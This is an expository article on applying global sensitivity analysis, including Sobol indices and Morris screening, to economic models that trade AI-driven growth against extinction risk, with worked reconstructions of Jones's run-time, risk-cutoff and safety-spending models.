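# Global sensitivity analysis of economic models that weigh AI-driven growth against extinction risk

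## What growth-versus-extinction models ask, and what sensitivity analysis adds

Global sensitivity analysis is a family of statistical methods for identifying which uncertain inputs account for the spread in a model's results. A growth-risk model is an economic model in which artificial intelligence (AI) raises consumption growth but could cause human extinction. Economists use such models to ask how much extinction risk is worth accepting for faster growth, or how much to spend on reducing that risk. The answers range from running a risky AI for decades to never switching it on, and they depend on inputs that nobody has measured.

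### The decision

The simplest growth-versus-extinction model comes from the Stanford economist Charles I. Jones. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023, published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024) supposes that AI raises the growth of consumption per person to 10% a year, compared with the 2% a year that the United States has averaged over the past 150 years. Each year of running the AI also carries a 1% risk of killing everyone. A planner chooses how long to run the AI to maximize expected well-being. A longer run makes people richer if they survive, but it also raises the chance of extinction.

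Under one standard assumption about how people value money, the best run time (R*) is 40 years if the risk of extinction is 1% a year, and zero if it is 2%. Over those 40 years, consumption rises about 55-fold and the chance of extinction is roughly one in three. Real income per person in the United States only doubled over the past 40 years, according to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research article *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024).

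The danger may also come all at once, when AI is adopted, in which case the planner needs the risk cutoff (p*), the largest one-time risk at which adoption still raises expected welfare. If AI is coming regardless, the remaining choice is how much to spend on making it safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates the spending share (s), the optimal fraction of GDP to spend on this each year. His benchmark is Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Jones told Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2026) that even a 1% chance of doom warrants economically large measures, so nobody needs to believe in a 90% chance to justify action.

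### The uncertain inputs

Forecasters disagree about the growth boost (g), the yearly growth rate of consumption that AI makes possible. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) turns several published forecasts into scenarios. The economist Daron Acemoglu's estimates imply that AI would add about 0.12 percentage points to trend growth of 2.07% a year. At the high end, Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks growth of 30% a year or more is possible by the end of the decade.

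The models represent extinction risk in two ways. The yearly hazard (h) is the rate at which extinction occurs while the AI runs, given that it has not already occurred. The one-time risk (p) is a single probability attached to adopting AI at all. Hazards add up over time, so at 1% a year for 40 years the accumulated hazard is 0.01 × 40 = 0.4, and the probability of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 33%. The probability is below 40% because each year's hazard applies only if humanity has survived until then. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) does the same calculation by month, with a hazard of 0.01 a month giving an 11% chance of catastrophe within a year. A "1% risk" therefore implies a probability of extinction about 33 times higher in a 40-year hazard model than in a one-time model. The evidence behind either number is thin. Jones describes his hazards of 1% and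 2% as "completely made up", and the survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that he cites in the spending paper gives median estimates of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question.

Utility curvature (γ) describes how fast extra consumption loses value. Utility measures well-being, with death at zero. Jones's calibration sets today's consumption at 1 and today's utility at 6. With γ = 1, or logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds 0.69 to utility, so a 55-fold rise brings it to about 10, and further growth raises it without limit. With γ = 2, the first doubling adds 0.5, the next adds 0.25, and utility is bounded, never passing 7 (own calculation). Even infinite consumption would then improve on the present by only one-sixth, so a planner has little reason to risk losing 6 units of utility to gain at most 1.

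That starting figure of 6 is the value of a life-year (v), measured in years of average consumption. American agencies value a typical life at around $10 million, which for a 40-year-old with 40 years left comes to $250,000 a year, about six times a yearly consumption of $40,000. Pricing life this way is routine in cost-benefit analysis, and it explains why the models' recommended sums can be very large. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to such a person, more than a year of American GDP per head.

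Small revisions to v can matter a good deal. In the spending paper, Jones uses the 2023 figure for consumption per person, $56,000, and dividing by that instead of $40,000 gives a v of about 4.5. In his simplest model, running the AI is worthwhile as long as v is below g/h, which is 10/2 = 5 at the higher hazard of 2%. With logarithmic utility, the newer figure therefore raises the best run time at that hazard from zero to a little over five years (own calculation).

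Discounting gives future well-being less weight than present well-being. At 1% a year, well-being a century away counts for 37% of its present worth, and at 2% for 14%. A low discount rate gives more weight to the future that extinction would destroy, so it usually lowers the risk a planner will accept. But Jones found that if AI also lengthens lives, a planner who cares more about the future may accept more risk, because future people enjoy the longer lives too. The discount rate is also hard to separate from extinction risk, since a future that may never arrive already counts for less. In *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), the discount rate for social welfare equals the death rate plus the extinction risk, minus the birth rate.

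Models of safety spending need two more inputs. The mitigable share (φ) is the fraction of the risk that unlimited spending could remove, and safety effectiveness (ξ) is the fraction of that mitigable risk that one year's GDP would remove. Jones sets both at one half and the risk without any spending (p0) at 1%. Spending a full year's GDP would then reduce the risk from 1% to 0.75%. There is no experiment or historical record from which to estimate ξ. Gan notes the same problem with the productivity of safety research, and looks for rules that hold at every productivity a regulator cannot rule out. This approach needs a worst case, but not the probability distributions that the methods described next require for every input.

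### From uncertain inputs to a variance

Danial Lashkari, in his slides *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, praised the spending paper as bold and noted the "huge uncertainty" about its underlying parameters. Modelers usually handle such uncertainty with Monte Carlo simulation. They give each input a probability distribution, then repeatedly draw a value for every input and compute the model's output, which produces a distribution of outputs.

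Suppose utility is logarithmic and the yearly hazard is equally likely to be 1% or 2%. The best run time is then 40 years at the lower hazard and zero at the higher one, with a mean of 20. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, which here is 20² = 400. The hazard accounts for all of this variance, because knowing the hazard is enough to determine the run time. Dividing up the variance is harder when curvature, growth and the value of a life-year are also uncertain.

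Uncertainty analysis measures how widely a model's answers vary, and sensitivity analysis traces that variation back to the inputs. Jones (2025) did a large uncertainty analysis. Across 10 million draws, the optimal spending share averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in 33% of the draws. He attributed the zeros to low extinction risk combined with safety spending that achieves little. He did not calculate how much the distribution would narrow if an input such as ξ or p0 were known.

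Work on the risk alone has the same gap. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, an online article with an interactive model, multiplies six probabilities on the path to an AI catastrophe and fits distributions to expert reviewers' differing estimates. Half of the resulting distribution lies below a 1% chance of catastrophe, and a tenth lies above 15%. This shows that the experts' views imply very different levels of risk, but not which of the six probabilities contributes most to the spread.

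Methods of sensitivity analysis differ in how much of the input space they cover:

- Local analysis measures the slope of the output at a single point. Near Jones's 40-year solution, raising the hazard from 1% to 1.01% shortens the best run time by about one year (own calculation). The slope is exact there and may be useless elsewhere.
- One-at-a-time analysis changes each input alone, often by a large amount, and returns it to a fixed baseline before moving the next. Jones's baseline spending share is 15.8% of GDP, for example, and it falls to 5.9% when φ drops from 0.5 to 0.2 and everything else stays put.
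- Global analysis varies all inputs together over their whole ranges and attributes the output's variation to them. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) sorts the global methods into screening, variance-based methods, and methods that work on a cheaper statistical stand-in for the model.

Variance-based methods produce two main numbers for each input. The first-order index (S) is the expected share of output variance that would disappear if we knew the input exactly. The total index (ST) is the share that involves the input, alone or in combination with others. The two differ when inputs interact, meaning that no sum of separate single-input effects can reproduce all of the output's variation. Inputs interact strongly in Jones's run times, where the effect of the hazard depends on γ. Doubling the hazard from 1% to 2% removes 40 years of AI use when γ = 1 but only 4.5 years when γ =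 2.

The results of a sensitivity analysis depend on the distributions the analyst picks, and the standard indices also assume that the inputs are independent. That assumption may not hold in growth-risk models. Jones argues that the growth boost and the hazard probably go together, because an AI powerful enough to transform living standards is also the kind most likely to be dangerous.

### Where the methods came from

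The Russian mathematician Ilya M. Sobol' published the variance-based approach in Russian in 1990 and in English translation in 1993. He showed how to write a model's output as the sum of a constant, a term for each input, a term for each pair of inputs, and so on up to a term that involves all of them. *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* (2014) explains that if the inputs are independent, the variances of these terms add up to the total variance of the output. Dividing each variance by the total gives the Sobol indices. Toshimitsu Homma and Andrea Saltelli introduced the total index in 1996. With it, the analyst doesn't have to compute a separate index for every combination of inputs, and a model with ten inputs has more than a thousand combinations.

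In "Factorial sampling plans for preliminary computational experiments" (1991), the statistician Max D. Morris proposed a method for computer models that have so many inputs and take so long to run that a full analysis is impractical. The method picks random starting points, moves one input at a time by one step, and divides the change in output by the step to get an "elementary effect". Averaging each input's elementary effects over many starting points gives a rough ranking of the inputs, and a wide spread in those effects can indicate curvature or interaction. *Application of Stochastic and Deterministic Techniques for Uncertainty Quantification and Sensitivity Analysis* (2019), a study of energy systems, calls the method the global version of one-at-a-time analysis. Analysts often use it to screen out less influential inputs, then compute Sobol indices for those that remain.

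### What exists for growth-risk models

Economists have mostly used older methods to report how sensitive these models are to their inputs. *The A.I. Dilemma* tabulates results for a few values of γ against a few hazards, growth scenarios or mortality rates. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) has many panels that vary the AI growth rate and the rate of time preference while the rest of the scenario stays fixed. These tables change two inputs together, which a one-at-a-time analysis does not do. They show, for instance, that a planner facing a nearly negligible long-run extinction risk would still give up a substantial share of consumption to avoid it, especially when time preference is low and AI growth is fast. Jones's spending paper adds bars that each show the effect of changing one parameter, and the Monte Carlo histograms.

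Searches of arXiv and the wider web in December 2026 found no Sobol or Morris analysis of a growth-risk model, though they could easily have missed one in an appendix or an unpublished draft. The closest published case is *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), which computes first-order Sobol indices for whether AI research becomes self-accelerating, but its model has no extinction risk to trade against growth. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) varies thirteen inputs jointly in a welfare model of releasing AI models for anyone to download. How often each release policy comes out best depends strongly on the bounds chosen for the inputs, which is a reason to be cautious about any such ranking.

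Computing power cannot explain the gap, because Jones's spending model has only five uncertain inputs and solves almost instantly, and his 10 million draws are far more than a Sobol analysis of it would need. Habit seems the likelier reason. Economists are used to reading tables of alternative parameter values, and a table is enough to show that γ = 1 and γ = 2 lead to very different policies. Such a table does not show how much of the overall disagreement comes from γ. For the growth-risk models, that share has to be newly calculated from the published formulas and tables.

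## Three published models written as inputs and outputs

Sensitivity analysis treats a model as a function that returns one number for each set of inputs. To run a model on randomly sampled inputs, an analyst needs a formula or solver for the output and a list of inputs with a range for each. Jones's two papers contain enough detail to write down three such functions, whose outputs are the run time, the risk cutoff and the spending share.

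Lashkari showed that the run-time and spending models are versions of the same problem. In each, a planner chooses an action (a run time or a spending share) to maximize expected utility over two states of the world, one with a catastrophe and one without. The action affects both the probability of catastrophe and how well off people are.

### Run time

Running the AI for R years multiplies consumption by e^(gR), and humanity survives with probability e^(−hR). Jones simplifies by letting all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, after which survivors consume the same amount forever. If N people each get utility u(c) per year and the planner discounts the future at rate ρ, expected welfare is

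e^(−hR) × N × u(c) / ρ

N and ρ multiply the whole expression, so they change its size but not the value of R at which it peaks. The discount rate therefore has no effect on the best run time and would explain none of its variance in a sensitivity analysis. This is only because the model has no delay between the danger and the reward.

Running the AI slightly longer has an expected cost of h × u(c), the hazard times the utility that extinction would destroy. The gain is g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is marginal utility, the extra utility from one more unit of consumption. The planner stops when the two are equal, which happens at the consumption level c* where

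v(c*) = g/h

Here v(c) measures how many years of consumption a life-year is worth to someone who consumes c. To calculate it, divide utility u(c) by the product c × u′(c). It rises as people get richer. The planner runs the AI until v rises from 6 today to the target g/h, which Jones calls the "A.I. Benefit-Cost" ratio. With growth g of 10% and a hazard h of 1%, the target is 10.

Utility curvature determines how long that rise takes. With logarithmic utility, v increases by exactly gR over R years, so the stopping rule becomes v + gR = g/h, and

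R* = max(0, 1/h − v/g)

Jones's numbers give 1/0.01 − 6/0.10 = 100 − 60 = 40 years. At a hazard of 2%, the same expression is 50 − 60 = −10, so the answer is zero.

For γ above 1, Jones writes utility as ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where the constant ū is the upper bound on utility. Setting today's consumption to 1 makes ū equal to v + 1/(γ−1), or 7 when γ = 2. The stopping rule then gives

R* = max(0, ln[(g/h + 1/(γ−1)) / (v + 1/(γ−1))] / (g(γ−1)))

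With γ = 2, the run time is ln(11/7)/0.1, or 4.5 years. Consumption rises by 57% and the chance of extinction is 4%. With γ = 3, the run time is 2.4 years, consumption rises by 27%, and the chance of extinction is 2%.

The formulas show more clearly than Jones's table that curvature affects how long to run the AI but not whether to run it, because R* is positive exactly when g/h exceeds v, whatever the value of γ. They also show that most of the fall from 40 years to 4.5 happens close to γ = 1. The best run time falls to 22 years at γ = 1.1 and 8 years at γ = 1.5 (own calculation), so it matters a great deal whether an analyst's range for γ starts at 1 or slightly above it.

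Faster growth can lengthen or shorten the best run time. With logarithmic utility and a 1% hazard, the best run time is 40 years at g = 10%, 70 years at 20% and 88 years at 50%. It can never exceed 1/h, which is 100 years here. With γ = 2, the run time rises from 4.5 years at 10% growth to 5.5 years at 20%, then falls to 4.0 years at 50% (own calculation). It falls because very fast growth takes people to the target sooner, and they then have little reason to keep accepting risk.

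The starting value of 6 for v describes someone with average American consumption. Jones notes that poorer people should be more willing to gamble, since extra consumption is worth more to them. How much more willing they are depends on γ. A higher γ usually gives a more cautious answer, but for poorer people it can give a less cautious one. For someone who consumes half the average and faces a 2% hazard, the target is 5. With γ = 1, a life-year is worth 5.3 years of that person's consumption, and the best run time is zero. With γ = 2, it is worth 2.5 years, and the best run time is 5.4 years (own calculation). The reversal occurs because Jones makes all the utility functions agree at average consumption, and they diverge below it.

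### Risk cutoff

In the cutoff model, time passes explicitly. People die at a yearly mortality rate m and consumption grows at rate g. The planner discounts at r, the rate of time preference minus the birth rate. With today's consumption set to 1, welfare per person alive today is

U(g, m) = (v + 1/(γ−1)) / (r + m) − (1/(γ−1)) / (r + m + (γ−1)g)

The first term is the welfare people would have if they enjoyed the maximum possible utility from now on. The second is the shortfall that comes from having finite consumption, and faster growth shrinks it. Adopting AI changes g and perhaps m, but kills everyone immediately with probability p. Adoption is worthwhile if (1 − p) × U(AI) is greater than U(no AI), so the cutoff is

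p* = 1 − U(no AI) / U(AI)

Jones sets r at 1%. Without AI, growth is 2% and mortality is 1% a year (a life expectancy of 100 years). With γ = 2, welfare without AI is 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 350 − 25 = 325. If AI raises growth to 10%, welfare becomes 350 − 1/0.12 = 341.7, and the cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7 = 4.9%. Faster growth can only reduce the 25 being subtracted, so even a "singularity", which in this model means immediate infinite consumption, raises welfare only to 350, for a cutoff of 7.1%.

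Jones published twelve cutoffs:

| γ | 10% growth, mortality 1% | 10% growth, mortality 0.5% | Infinite consumption, mortality 1% | Infinite consumption, mortality 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

The formula reproduces all twelve values, which come from the 2023 working paper. Jones's slides from August 2025 (Jones) give the cutoff for γ of 2 or 3 as "2% or less", which fits the 1.9% in the table but not the 4.9%.

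The top row uses γ = 1.01 because the formula divides by zero at γ = 1. At γ = 1, utility is logarithmic and the formula is U = v/(r + m) + g/(r + m)², which gives 36.4% for the first column (own calculation). With logarithmic utility and infinite consumption, the cutoff is 100%, so the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and treats it as a reason to prefer γ above 1.

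Halving mortality reduces r + m from 2% to 1.5%, which increases the first term of the welfare formula by a third. The upper bound on utility does not limit this gain, as it does the gain from faster growth. Jones explains that longer lives are "in the same units" as extinction risk. If AI halved mortality and left growth at 2%, the cutoff with γ = 2 would be 25.8%, about five times the cutoff with the growth boost alone (own calculation). Which input matters more depends on γ. When utility is close to logarithmic, infinite consumption raises the cutoff far more than longer lives do.

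The discount rate does not cancel out here, and lowering it can raise or lower the cutoff. Jones lowered r from 1% to −0.45%, which gives the future much more weight. With infinite consumption, γ = 2 and unchanged mortality, the cutoff fell from 7.1% to 3.1%. With halved mortality, it rose from 30.4% to 91.2%, because r + m in the world with AI is then only 0.05%, which makes the value of that future very large.

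Jones uses a simpler example to argue that this result does not depend on faster population growth, which occurs in the model because the birth rate stays constant while fewer people die. In the example, a fixed number of people are born each year and everyone lives for a fixed time. Doubling that lifespan doubles the population, and a planner who adds up everyone's well-being without discounting would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction for that gain.

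Curvature can also reverse the effect of discounting, even when AI does not affect mortality. At 10% growth, the same reduction in r lowers the cutoff from 4.9% to 2.4% with γ = 2 but raises it from 35% to 56% with γ = 1.01 (own calculation). Jones tabulated the effect of lower discounting only for infinite consumption and described the results for 10% growth as very similar. That holds for γ = 2, but near logarithmic utility, lower discounting moves the cutoff in opposite directions in the two cases.

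Welfare in this model is finite only if r + m is positive, both with and without AI. An analyst who draws discounting and mortality separately from wide ranges will sometimes get combinations that make the formula meaningless. Discarding those draws breaks the independence between inputs that the standard Sobol indices require.

### Spending share

In the spending model, AI is coming anyway and the danger arrives after T years. Until then, people spend a share s of GDP on safety each year and consume the rest. The probability of extinction is

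p(s) = (1 − φ)p0 + φp0 × e^(−as), where a = −T × ln(1 − ξ)

The first part is the risk that spending cannot remove. The second shrinks as spending rises, at a rate set by a. The formula for a follows from the definition of safety effectiveness. Spending a total of one year's GDP over the whole period means s = 1/T, which leaves a fraction e^(−a/T) = 1 − ξ of the mitigable risk. With Jones's baseline of ξ = 0.5 and T = 10, a is 6.93.

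Survivors keep the rest of their lives, and W is the value of those remaining years. Jones converts the $10 million value of a life into about 180 years of average consumption, V, which assumes 40 years left to live. After ten years only 30 remain, which reduces the value to 135 years of consumption, and discounting at 1% a year over the same ten years reduces it to about 122. Jones explains this adjustment in words and with one worked example but gives no general formula. The formula W = V × (1 − T/40) × 0.99^T, where T is the number of years elapsed, appears to be correct, since it reproduces the published spending shares of 16.9% for T = 5 and 10.2% for T = 20 (own calculation).

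The best spending share balances the consumption people give up against the lives they expect to save. Jones sets γ at 2, so the marginal utility of consumption is 1/(1 − s)². The marginal benefit of safety spending is aφp0W × e^(−as). Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

e^(as) = aφp0W(1 − s)²

The left side rises with s and the right side falls, so they cross at most once. The crossing point has no simple formula, but a computer can find it almost instantly. At baseline, aφp0W = 6.93 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 122 = 4.23. Both sides are then about 3.0 at s = 0.158, so the best share is 15.8% of GDP. Spending this much removes two-thirds of the mitigable risk and lowers the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.67%.

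At s = 0 the left side is 1 and the right side is aφp0W. If aφp0W is 1 or less, the first dollar of safety spending is worth no more than it costs, and the best share is zero.

Jones also offers an approximation, s ≈ φp0W − 1/(ξT), which shows the logic well. The first term is what people would pay to remove all the mitigable risk, and the second is a deduction for the limited effect of spending. At baseline, the approximation gives 0.60 − 0.20 = 40% of GDP, but the exact answer is 15.8%. It is more accurate when spending is small (10% against an exact 8.3% when p0 is 0.5%). Random sampling requires the exact equation because the approximation can be this far off.

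The risk p0, the mitigable share φ and the value of life V appear in the equation only as a product, so halving any one of them lowers spending from 15.8% to 8.3% of GDP. Safety effectiveness ξ enters through a, which is on both sides of the equation. Spending first rises with ξ, because more effective safety work justifies a larger budget, and then falls, because once the work is very effective a smaller budget is enough. With the other inputs at baseline, spending peaks at about 15.9% of GDP when ξ is 0.47 (own calculation), close to Jones's baseline of 0.5.

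A longer waiting time T gives safety spending more years to work, but it also leaves fewer years of people's lives to save and discounts those years more heavily.

### Jones's Monte Carlo results

Jones gave each of the five inputs a uniform distribution, which makes every value in a range equally likely:

| Input | Baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk without spending (p0) | 1% | 0% to 2% |
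| Mitigable share (φ) | 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| Safety effectiveness (ξ) | 0.5 | 0 to 0.99 |
| Value of remaining life (V), in years of consumption | 180 | 90 to 270 |
| Years until the danger arrives (T) | 10 | 5 to 20 |

Curvature stayed at 2 and the yearly discount factor at 0.99, so these simulations contain no information about the effect of γ, which dominates the other two models. The main case also gives no value to future generations. Jones also reported two variations:

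| Case | Mean spending share | Draws with zero spending | Draws with at least 1% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main case | 8.1% | 33.1% | 65.1% |
| Some value for future generations | 18.4% | 15.0% | 84.2% |
| p0 between 0% and 10% | 20.7% | 12.8% | 86.5% |

Integrating the zero-spending condition over the five ranges, treating the inputs as independent, also gives 33.1% (own calculation). This is good evidence that the equation and the reconstructed formula for W match those Jones used.

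Spending is exactly zero in a third of the draws and between zero and 1% of GDP in fewer than 2%, while the rest are spread over much larger values. Among the draws with any spending, the mean is about 12% of GDP (own calculation). A single variance for this output therefore combines variation in whether to spend anything with variation in how much to spend.

The mean of 8.1% is also well below the baseline answer of 15.8%. A small part of the gap arises because the average T is 12.5 years, not 10, but setting every input to its average still gives 14.4% (own calculation). The rest arises because spending rises less than proportionally with the size of the mitigable risk, so low draws lower the mean more than high draws raise it. Using best guesses for all five inputs therefore gives a much higher figure than averaging over the uncertainty.

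In the case with future generations, Jones adds one future population as large as today's and values each future life at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old. The paper describes this as equivalent to tripling the value of life and reports that the baseline share rises from 15.8% to 29.5%. Tripling W, however, raises the share only to 27.4%. Reproducing the published figure requires multiplying W by about 3.7, which is the result if the ten-year wait shortens the lives of present people but not those of future people (own calculation).

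Later versions have not changed the main results. Jones's August 2025 slides have the same equation, ranges and simulation results, and a Stanford GSB article from January 2026 still reports those results. The published version, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), is a chapter in a University of Chicago Press book. Its abstract repeats the conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios.

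In *Existential AI risk*, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) questions Jones's assumption that the cost of extinction is the sum of the costs of all the individual deaths. None of the five ranges covers this assumption. Governments may not value extinction that way. From American spending on asteroid defense, Chevalier estimates that the United States implicitly valued each life at around $0.75 million, compared with $7.5 million in Jones's calculation. The estimate is rough and describes what governments do, not what they should do. But cutting W to a tenth lowers aφp0W from 4.23 to 0.42, and the best spending share at baseline becomes zero (own calculation). Jones's range for V stops at half the baseline, so the simulations don't include values this low.

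### How other models change the list of inputs

Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* replaces the single extinction risk with four probabilities: that transformative AI arrives (p1), that it takes over decision-making (p2), that its goals are misaligned from the start (p3), and that an initially aligned system cannot correct its goals later (p4). The overall risk is p1p2p3 + p1p2(1 − p3)p4. Setting all four to one half gives 19%. Many other combinations give the same risk, but they don't all imply the same economic growth. In other versions of the model, extinction comes at a later date, or the hazard builds up as consumption grows. The preferred case has γ = 1.5, a discount rate of 3% and AI growth of 30% a year. A planner would then accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%. (One passage has 0.0028%, but the paper's table and summary both support 0.28%.)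 If extinction were certain to come eventually, the planner would accept it only if it were at least 196 years away.

Growiec and Prettner's cutoffs are far more sensitive to curvature (γ) than Jones's because the two models take different inputs. Jones fixes the value of a life-year (v) at 6 years of consumption and adjusts the utility function to match. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a subsistence level of consumption, and their published cutoffs imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. Changing γ therefore also changes v, which is about 11 years of consumption with γ = 1, 430 years with γ = 1.5 and 47,000 years with γ = 2 (own calculation). With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the cutoff falls from 45% at γ = 1 to about 0.001% at γ = 2. A variance decomposition of this model would attribute to curvature effects that Jones's model assigns to a separate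 input.

Growiec and Prettner also calculate that, with logarithmic utility and the same growth and discounting, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This figure isn't comparable with Jones's spending share, because Jones's spending lasts only until the danger arrives and only partly reduces the risk.

In Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020), the hazard depends on how much the economy produces in each of two sectors, one making consumption goods and the other making safety. Growth raises the hazard at first, but as people get richer they value extra consumption less and put more resources into safety, so the hazard later falls. Faster growth can then reduce the total risk, because the economy gets through the dangerous stage sooner. This cannot happen in Jones's run-time model, where every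 year of AI growth carries the same hazard.

*The Economics of p(doom)* summarizes a later version, written with the economist Philip Trammell, in which the hazard is proportional to C^ε × x^β. C is consumption, and x is the share of output that people consume rather than give up for safety. The exponents ε and β measure how strongly consumption raises the hazard and how strongly giving up output lowers it. If they are equal, doubling consumption leaves the hazard unchanged only if x halves. Humanity avoids eventual extinction only if x falls toward zero fast enough. An analyst would therefore sample ε, β and the initial hazard, and the yearly hazard would become an output.

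Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) leaves out consumption growth and counts only the lives of people who already exist. Its basic inputs are mortality (m0 and m1) and quality of life (q0 and q1) before and after superintelligence. Launching immediately is better than never launching if the risk is below 1 − (q0 × m1)/(q1 × m0). Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, if medicine could keep everyone's mortality at the level of a healthy 20-year-old. If quality of life stays the same, the cutoff is 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. It would be 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years of life (own calculation). Almost all of the difference from Jones's cutoffs comes from how much longer people might live.

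Bostrom then adds the option to wait, which introduces three inputs: the initial risk, the speed of safety progress and a discount rate. The optimal delay is longest when safety progress is fairly slow. If progress is fast, a short wait is enough, and if it is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths in the meantime. Another version splits the wait into the time before the AI exists and a pause afterwards, when researchers can study the real system and progress is faster at first. In this version, pauses of a few months to a few years are often best. Bostrom's curvature parameter is 0.26, but it applies to years of life, so it cannot share a range with Jones's γ. When Bostrom adds safety tests, the output becomes a policy that depends on the test results instead of a date, so an analyst would first have to choose a number to decompose, such as the expected delay.

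Tom Houlden's extension (2024) stays closer to Jones. According to Bostrom, it adds economic growth without AI, and safety progress from pausing or from investment. Even a simple version of the first addition makes the run-time model depend on the discount rate again. If utility is logarithmic and consumption keeps growing at a rate g0 after the AI has delivered its gains, the best run time becomes 1/h − (v + g0/ρ)/g, or zero if that is negative. With g0 at 2%, Jones's 40 years fall to 30 if the discount rate is 2%, and to 20 if it is 1% (own calculation, not Houlden's). The planner takes less risk because extinction now destroys a future that would have kept improving without AI, and a lower discount rate gives that future more weight.

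Safety progress during a pause could matter even more. With logarithmic utility and no other growth, a pause that cut the hazard from 2% to 1% would raise the best run time after the pause from zero to 40 years. The analyst would need a range for how quickly the hazard falls during a pause, a rate as hard to measure as the effectiveness of safety spending.

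## How Sobol indices divide the variance among inputs

Jones's run-time model is small enough to split into Sobol's constant, single-input and joint pieces by hand. Suppose that utility curvature (γ) is either 1 or 2 and the yearly hazard (h) is either 1% or 2%, with all four combinations equally likely. The best run times, in years, are:

| | h = 1% | h = 2% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 40 | 0 | 20 |
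| γ = 2 | 4.5 | 0 | 2.25 |
| Average | 22.25 | 0 | 11.1 |

### Splitting the output into pieces

The constant is the overall mean, 11.1 years. The piece for curvature is each row's average minus that mean, which is +8.9 years for γ = 1 and −8.9 for γ = 2. The piece for the hazard is each column's average minus the same mean, which is +11.1 years at 1% and −11.1 at 2%.

Adding these pieces to the mean does not reproduce the table, because the two inputs interact. For γ = 1 and a 1% hazard, the sum is 31.1 years, but the correct value is 40. For γ = 2 and a 2% hazard, the sum is −8.9 years, which is impossible. A further piece for the pair of inputs corrects the sums by adding 8.9 years in those two cells and subtracting 8.9 years in the other two (own calculation).

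With any number of inputs, the same procedure gives

Y = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(Xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) + … + f₁₂…ₙ(X₁, …, Xₙ)

Y is the output and f₀ is its mean. E[Y|Xᵢ] is the average output when Xᵢ is fixed and all the other inputs vary. The single-input piece fᵢ is E[Y|Xᵢ] − f₀. The pair piece fᵢⱼ is E[Y|Xᵢ, Xⱼ] minus f₀, fᵢ and fⱼ, so it contains only the joint effect of the two inputs. Pieces for three or more inputs follow the same rule. A model with n inputs has 2ⁿ pieces, including the constant f₀, so Jones's spending model, which has five inputs, has 32.

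*Higher order Sobol' indices* (Owen, Dick and Chen, 2013) traces this decomposition to the statistician Wassily Hoeffding in 1948. Sobol' reached it by a different route in 1969. In *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates* (2001), he called the indices themselves "more or less evident" and said the main breakthrough was an algorithm for estimating them directly from runs of the model.

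### Why the variances add up

Each piece averages to zero over any one of its own inputs. In the run-time example, every row and every column of the pair piece contains one +8.9 and one −8.9. Because the pieces average to zero in this way, any two different pieces are uncorrelated. For example, at a given γ, the curvature piece is the same for both hazards while the pair piece averages to zero over them, so their product also averages to zero. The same argument works for any two different pieces, because at least one input appears in only one of them.

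The decomposition requires independent inputs. If a 1% hazard were more likely when γ = 1 than when γ = 2, the positive and negative values of the interaction term would no longer cancel within each row.

Francom and Nachtsheim (2025), in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, lay out the remaining algebra. Square both sides of the decomposition, subtract f₀² and take averages. The cross-products disappear, leaving

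Var(Y) = Σ Vᵢ + Σ Vᵢⱼ + … + V₁₂…ₙ

where each V is the variance of one piece. For the run times, curvature contributes 79, the hazard 124 and the pair 79, for a total variance of about 281. The shares are 28%, 44% and 28% (own calculation). When γ was fixed at 1, the hazard accounted for all of the variance. Uncertainty about curvature cuts the hazard's separate share to less than half, even though the hazard is no less uncertain than before.

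### First-order, group and total indices

The first-order index of an input X is the variance of its own piece divided by the total:

S = Var(E[Y|X]) / Var(Y)

The numerator, Var(E[Y|X]), measures how much the average output varies with X. If every value of X gives the same average output, S is zero. Learning X removes a fraction S of the output's variance on average, because the total variance equals Var(E[Y|X]) plus the average variance that remains once X is known.

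The group index for Xᵢ and Xⱼ measures the share of the variance that the two inputs explain together. It is Var(E[Y|Xᵢ, Xⱼ]) / Var(Y), which equals Sᵢ + Sⱼ + Sᵢⱼ. The pair index Sᵢⱼ is the share that comes from their interaction alone. Sobol' gives the example of a model whose inputs are the amounts of two chemical elements. If the output depends mainly on compounds that contain both elements, Sᵢⱼ can be much larger than either Sᵢ or Sⱼ, and a ranking by first-order indices would miss the elements' importance.

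The total index collects every piece in which an input appears:

ST = 1 − Var(E[Y|all inputs except X]) / Var(Y)

ST is the fraction of the variance that would remain, on average, if an analyst learned every input except X. In the run-time example, ST is 0.56 for curvature and 0.72 for the hazard.

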